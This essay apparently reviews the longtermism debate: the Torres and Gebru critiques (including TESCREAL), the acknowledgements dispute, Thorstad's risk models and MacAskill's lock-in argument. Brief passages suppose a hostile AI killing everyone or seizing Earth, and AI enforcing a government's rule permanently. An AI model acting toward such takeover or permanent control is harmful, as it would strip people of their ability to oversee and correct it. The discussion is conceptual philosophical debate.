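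An error of this kind would not refute longtermism. If extreme warming is more likely to destroy civilisation than MacAskill believes, longtermists should worry about it more. Torres's deeper complaint is that longtermists rank climate change low even when they agree about how many people it will kill. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI.

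Balwit replies that calling something less than an existential risk doesn't mean not caring about it, just as calling a crime murder rather than genocide doesn't excuse it. She adds that philanthropists spend $5–9 billion a year on climate change, and governments and companies spend hundreds of billions, so the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. She expects almost all longtermists would want society to spend much more on climate.

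This reply leaves one part of the complaint unanswered. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) accepts that MacAskill takes climate change seriously and favours decarbonisation, but observes that he raises its injustice in a single passage and never develops the point because he is too occupied with whether civilisation will collapse. The philosopher Alice Crary makes a related criticism of longtermism as a whole, that it leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. If those structures cause the damage, looking for the best use of the next dollar may never lead anyone to question them. MacAskill could answer that his idea of lock-in is about bad institutions, and nothing in his premises stops him from studying the economy. But Crary's criticism is about what longtermists have chosen to examine. Torres thinks this choice also explains why longtermism appeals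 to billionaires, since it lets them worry less about poverty and believe they are better people for doing so.

### The acknowledgements

Torres's *Bulletin* article also alleged misconduct. MacAskill's acknowledgements thank 30 scientists and a research group for advice on climate, and Torres claimed that five of these people had never been consulted.

John Halstead, who wrote the report *Climate change and longtermism* as research for the book, protested in *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*. He said that the magazine's climate editor had asked about the five before publication, and that MacAskill had told her by email that his team had consulted four of them. The fifth had been too busy to comment, and the team had thanked that person by mistake, which it would correct in later editions. The team had asked about 106 experts for feedback. An unsigned comment below the article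 gives the same account and figure, so Halstead very probably wrote that too.

According to Halstead, the *Bulletin* published the accusation with an editor's note giving the other side, then repeated the accusation on Twitter. It refused to print a correction or apologise, saying the note gave readers balance. Torres also claimed to have written to every scientist MacAskill thanked. A reader commenting on Halstead's letter reported that one of them, Peter Watson, denied having heard from Torres about the article.

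Halstead offered to show the magazine evidence that the four had been consulted, but his letter doesn't include any. If his account is right, the accusation was wrong about four of the five people, and a magazine that had heard this beforehand should not have repeated it without qualification. None of this supports MacAskill's claim about crops, since his advisers, as he says in the book, don't necessarily agree with him. His email replies directly to Torres about whom he consulted, but it doesn't address whether he was right.

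### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), published in the online journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres ask why so many technology companies want to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could do more or less any intellectual task. They find the answer in seven overlapping movements, whose initials make up the acronym:

- **Transhumanism** aims to improve human bodies and minds through technology.
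- **Extropianism** was an early transhumanist movement that hoped for unlimited progress and much longer lives.
- **Singularitarianism** expects machines more intelligent than humans to transform the world abruptly.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through the universe.
- **Rationalism** here means an online community that tries to reason better and worries a good deal about AI.
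- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** are the two movements MacAskill helped to create.

Gebru and Torres group these movements together because they share origins and members, and because many of their followers hope for a future transformed by technology. The connection to eugenics comes mainly through transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised that word in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that, because of this history, racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people building general AI. They say these people build systems that harm marginalised groups and use talk of "safety" to avoid being held to account.

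Much of this has little to do with MacAskill, because the paper is mainly about people who run AI companies, and he does not run one. Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that not everyone connected with these movements holds all of their views. The paper's criticism applies to MacAskill only if longtermism has inherited something objectionable from the older movements or helps to justify what the companies are doing.

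None of MacAskill's three premises ranks people by heredity, race or ability, and someone who had never heard of Huxley could accept all of them. Responding to an earlier version of the charge, Balwit compared transhumanism with medicine, which also has a history of abuses, including experiments on prisoners of war. We don't conclude from these abuses that medical trials are wrong. But we trust medicine partly because doctors identified what had gone wrong and adopted rules about consent. Gebru and Torres can fairly ask whether longtermists have examined their own history in the same way.

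Longtermists, like eugenicists, judge present choices by the quality of the future population, though in a very different way. It therefore makes sense to check whether they have also kept the eugenicists' habit of valuing some people above others. Beckstead's passage is the most troubling example in Torres's writings, but Beckstead's reason concerned the economies of rich countries, not anyone's genes. To establish that longtermism descends from eugenics, Gebru and Torres would have to show that the old attitudes caused the new ones, not just that the two movements had members in common.

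Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk*, calls the seven movements a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and questions whether the acronym is useful. One reason for doubt is that it covers both people who want to build general AI as soon as possible and people who think it may kill everyone. Gebru and Torres can reply that both groups believe general AI would decide humanity's future, and that this shared belief makes building it seem more important than fixing the AI that already harms people.

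Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to give up on general AI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test against safety rules written for each task. A longtermist could agree for a different reason, since a company that never builds general AI can't lose control of it. Balwit writes that many longtermists would slow technology down if they could. They mostly don't campaign for a halt because they think one is very unlikely, so they work with the safety teams at leading AI companies instead. Gebru and Torres see this cooperation as part of the problem because it lets the companies present a dangerous project as a responsible one.

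## Thorstad: how much can we do for the far future, and can we know it?

Thorstad's objections don't depend on Setiya's doubts about extra lives or Torres's fears about ideology. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts for the sake of argument that we should maximise expected value and that every additional good life is a gain. Many longtermists also believe that humanity is in great danger. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that a risk this high makes work on reducing it less valuable unless the danger will soon pass, although most people would see it as a strong reason to do that work.

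### The value of one more century

In an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad credits his basic model to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that each century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, that each century carries the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and that any catastrophe means extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up the expected value of every century gives

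v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, leaving later risks alone. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century, worth v, and then face a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. So the gain is

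fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out because when risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future we save is shorter by the same proportion. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of one century. A cut of one percentage point gains less if risk is high, as pessimists believe. Going from 20% to 19% gains 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.

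This changes the result of Setiya's example, in which cutting extinction risk by one in a million saved 8 million expected lives because humanity would then last a million years. If each later century carries a 20% risk of extinction, we can expect only four more of them. At 800 million people per century, the cut saves about 3,200 expected future lives, plus 8,000 among people now alive. Saving a million people today is far better, even on the total view.

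Thorstad tries to rescue the longtermist's case by relaxing his assumptions. One change is to suppose that we could cut the risk in every future century by a tenth, but if the risk is 20% per century, this gains only five-ninths of v. Another is to suppose that later centuries will be more valuable because more people will live in them. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 4.5v at 20% risk, but 49,950v at 0.2% risk. Growth therefore helps optimists about survival far more than it helps pessimists.

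Thorstad also doubts that the population will grow as much as longtermists expect. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, explains that longtermists tend to assume future populations will be about as large as resources allow, whereas fertility has fallen as countries have grown richer. Ryan Greenblatt replied in the same online discussion that some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and few seem opposed to it. He also expects natural selection to raise fertility again eventually. A reasonable chance that Greenblatt is right is enough for an expected value calculation, but humanity would still have to survive long enough for such a large population to exist.

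### Will the danger pass?

The most promising rescue is the *time of perils hypothesis*, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently very low level. Suppose risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives the gain from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

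| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

If the risk later falls to 0.01% per century, humanity's expected future is about a million years. If the danger ends after this century, the gain is 2,000 times what it was in the simple model. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity would have only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of surviving the other forty-nine after surviving this one, and the benefit of eventual safety almost disappears.

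Thorstad sees no good reason to expect such a steep, early fall in risk. Pessimists think risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too little detail. Political unity, for example, might lead a country with 5% of the world's population to care twenty times as much about extinction, if it took everyone's interests into account. That is a large change, but much smaller than the pessimist needs.

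Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a technique for deflecting asteroids could be used to send them towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety.

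Settling space would protect humanity from a disaster on one planet. But Ord estimates the natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, and Thorstad thinks a hostile AI able to control the Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that a civilisation spread over many light years would have years to prepare before a catastrophe could cross between stars. Thorstad accepts this but says it will take many millennia to spread that far, and the table shows that little of the benefit would remain if risk stayed at 20% until then.

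The case looks better if space settlement is one of several protections. Carl Shulman, in a list on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page, predicts that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological attacks, local production to make economies easier to rebuild, and well-behaved AI to block hostile AI. He also imagines AI police enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. These predictions have little evidence behind them, but they address the man-made dangers that Thorstad says space settlement would leave in place. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is the most important argument for longtermists whose main concern is AI.

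To bring the expected gain down to the simple model's 0.1v, Thorstad would also have to show that an early fall to very low risk is extremely unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20% for ever. The expected gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still about 10v, a hundred times the simple model's answer. In 2022 Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and the later paper finds the arguments for it inconclusive, but neither verdict is enough to bring the gain back down to 0.1v.

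### MacAskill's answer: the future may soon settle

The dispute came up in the March 2025 online symposium that Tremlett hosted. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that the case for longtermism arguably depends a good deal on a time of perils, "as David argues", evidently meaning Thorstad. He asked whether MacAskill's work on improving the future, rather than prolonging it, depends on expecting lock-in soon. MacAskill replied that he considers lock-in "quite a bit more likely" than extinction this century. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. MacAskill's reply was about lock-in, so it does not directly rebut Thorstad's model.

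MacAskill gave his reasons five months later in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He addresses the objection that the effects of everything we do, short of preventing extinction, will fade over time. He compares history, which has been in constant flux, to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors had different values, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. He thinks general AI could remove all these limits on control.

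His main example is a world government that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it control of the police and army, and stores copies in many places. Whenever a later AI takes over some of the work, the government reloads the original to check that the new one has the same goals. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who would never want to rebel. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to attack, and whoever claims them first keeps them, several powers could share control instead.

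None of this needs to be possible at the start. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". He assumes that general AI will quite probably arrive in our lifetimes and greatly speed up technological progress, so these choices may come quickly.

He also argues that extinction is less special than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. And an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future must judge the AI's civilisation to be worse than ours, so they can't consistently say that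 we can predict our effect on whether civilisation exists but never on how good it will be.

That is a good answer to someone who thinks only extinction has predictable lasting effects, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in Thorstad's model. Suppose a lock-in made every century 10% better for as long as civilisation lasts. At a constant 20% risk, this would be worth only 0.4v, because civilisation would probably not last long. *High risk, low reward* itself suggests that uncertainty about survival should reduce the value of other attempts to improve the long-term future. So MacAskill also needs risk to fall early and stay low.

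But his argument gives a reason to expect this, because a regime that could prevent rebellion, foresee disasters and control dangerous weapons for millions of years would already have ended the time of perils. MacAskill therefore makes the same kind of assumption that Thorstad questions, but he supports it with the argument about AI that Thorstad sets aside. Their underlying disagreement is about whether advanced AI would make civilisation stable or keep producing new dangers.

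In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill argued that we probably are not. He can still hold that view while thinking lock-in fairly likely this century, since another century might matter more. But if lock-in would largely settle the future, a high chance of it soon makes our era at least a strong candidate for the most influential, so he has moved some way towards the view he argued against.

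Knowing that an effect will last helps a donor only if she can also predict whether it will be good or bad. MacAskill agrees, and requires that the effects predictably change the expected value of the future. He thinks some cases are clear. For example, preventing a global dictatorship should make the future better, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel. It is harder to tell whether a particular law or research grant makes a dictatorship less likely.

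### Which decisions does the far future settle?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how often the best option is one whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any alternative. He thinks this is rare, for three reasons.

The first is *rapid diminution*: very large long-term effects are usually so improbable that they add little to an action's expected value. The evidence comes from economists, who found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The commenter trammell objected, in the discussion that Mathers started, that the two cities might still be permanently ten years behind where they would have been. This is a fair point about the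 two cities, but a large permanent setback should also have appeared in the comparison between areas. Other events, such as the African slave trade, may have had longer effects, though Thorstad notes that these findings are disputed and that the immediate effects were also enormous.

His second reason is *washing out*: an action's possible good and bad long-run effects cancel in expectation because we can't predict them. For example, if you drive to work, you might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Thorstad argues that when we know almost nothing about long-run effects, we should treat good and bad ones as about equally likely, and that weak evidence should change this only a little. Forecasters have a mixed record even over 20 or 30 years, and few will predict anything centuries ahead.

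The third is *option unawareness*. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, each on a particular day, would change history for the better, but a donor with $5,000 doesn't know who they are. She is choosing among a handful of charities, probably none of which has comparable long-run effects.

### The asteroid reply

Thorstad concedes that a survey of large asteroids, which the US Congress funded in the 1990s, may avoid all three problems. Extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict impacts unusually well, and Congress knew about the option. trammell argues that this concession defeats the whole paper, because anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to an organisation that looks for asteroids. If this does more long-term good than the best ordinary charity does in the short term, far-future effects determine the best choice in every such decision, however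 badly other longtermist projects perform.

The logic is sound, and Thorstad says in his paper that one such option may be enough. Other participants answered that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, where his doubts are much stronger, and that asteroid monitoring may already be fully funded. The second answer matters more because trammell's claim was about which options exist, not how longtermists spend their money.

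Thorstad may have conceded too much, however. He says that even if we expect only 10¹³ future lives, the survey cost about $7 per life saved. But his stated inputs are a cost of $70 million, one catastrophic impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction. These give about $42,000 per life, or ten times the cost of saving someone with malaria nets.

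Greaves and MacAskill's figures raise a similar doubt. On their numbers, asteroid detection beats bed nets only if we expect more than about 8 × 10¹⁶ future lives, which would take about a billion years at today's population. A one-in-ten-million chance of the 10²⁴ lives in their main estimate would also be enough, but then the reply depends on a small probability of an enormous future, which Greaves and MacAskill themselves list among the weak points of their case. Thorstad's two papers are stronger together here, because if risk never falls very low, even his best example of a longtermist success may fail.

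Artūrs Kaņepājs, commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper, observed that longtermists already concentrate on extinction and other permanent changes because ordinary effects fade. The dispute is therefore partly about how much longtermism claims. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and leave open whether the far future determines the value of our options in nearly all choices and whether it would still do so after we had invested heavily in the most urgent projects.

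### Unpredictable, or impossible to compare?

Washing out is easy to confuse with *cluelessness*, which means being unable to judge whether an action's overall long-run consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. In what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect a good distant effect than a bad one, so we can ignore both. In complex cluelessness, we have real but conflicting reasons and don't know how to weigh them.

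Malaria nets, for example, save children's lives, but they may also change population growth, the economy and what governments provide. If these further effects wash out, we can ignore them and buy the nets for the children's sake. If we are clueless about them in the complex sense, we can't assume that they cancel, and we may not know whether buying the nets is better overall than doing nothing. Short-term charity therefore benefits from the argument that effects wash out, but complex cluelessness threatens it as well as longtermism. Thorstad acknowledges that the two ideas are hard to reconcile, because someone with complex cluelessness may have no grounds for treating good and bad effects as equally likely.

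Unawareness also takes two forms. Thorstad is concerned with actions we haven't thought of. Greaves and MacAskill discuss "conscious unawareness", in which we know that our actions may have important consequences we haven't thought of, as part of the problem of cluelessness. To address unawareness of actions, they propose funding research that finds and compares new options. Thorstad agrees that this may help when a few hours of reading would reveal the option, but he has in mind options that are much harder to find.

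Research is less help with unknown consequences, because we can't tell how many remain. We can represent this ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. If an action looks good on some probabilities in the range and bad on others, we can't say it is better than doing nothing. Greaves and MacAskill don't think that "any plausible degree of imprecision" would undermine their argument. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* quotes and disputes this reply, arguing that unawareness may make our estimates so imprecise that concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

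Their reply seems incomplete, because it relies on a judgement that the plausible range is narrow enough, and consequences nobody has thought of could make it wider. Thorstad gives an example from AI. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. He thinks they may instead have helped to fund a company that will build dangerous systems, and they lost their places on its board in late 2023 after a dispute. A donor who listed the possible outcomes beforehand might have included failure, but she could easily have left out the possibility that her gift would speed up the technology she feared.
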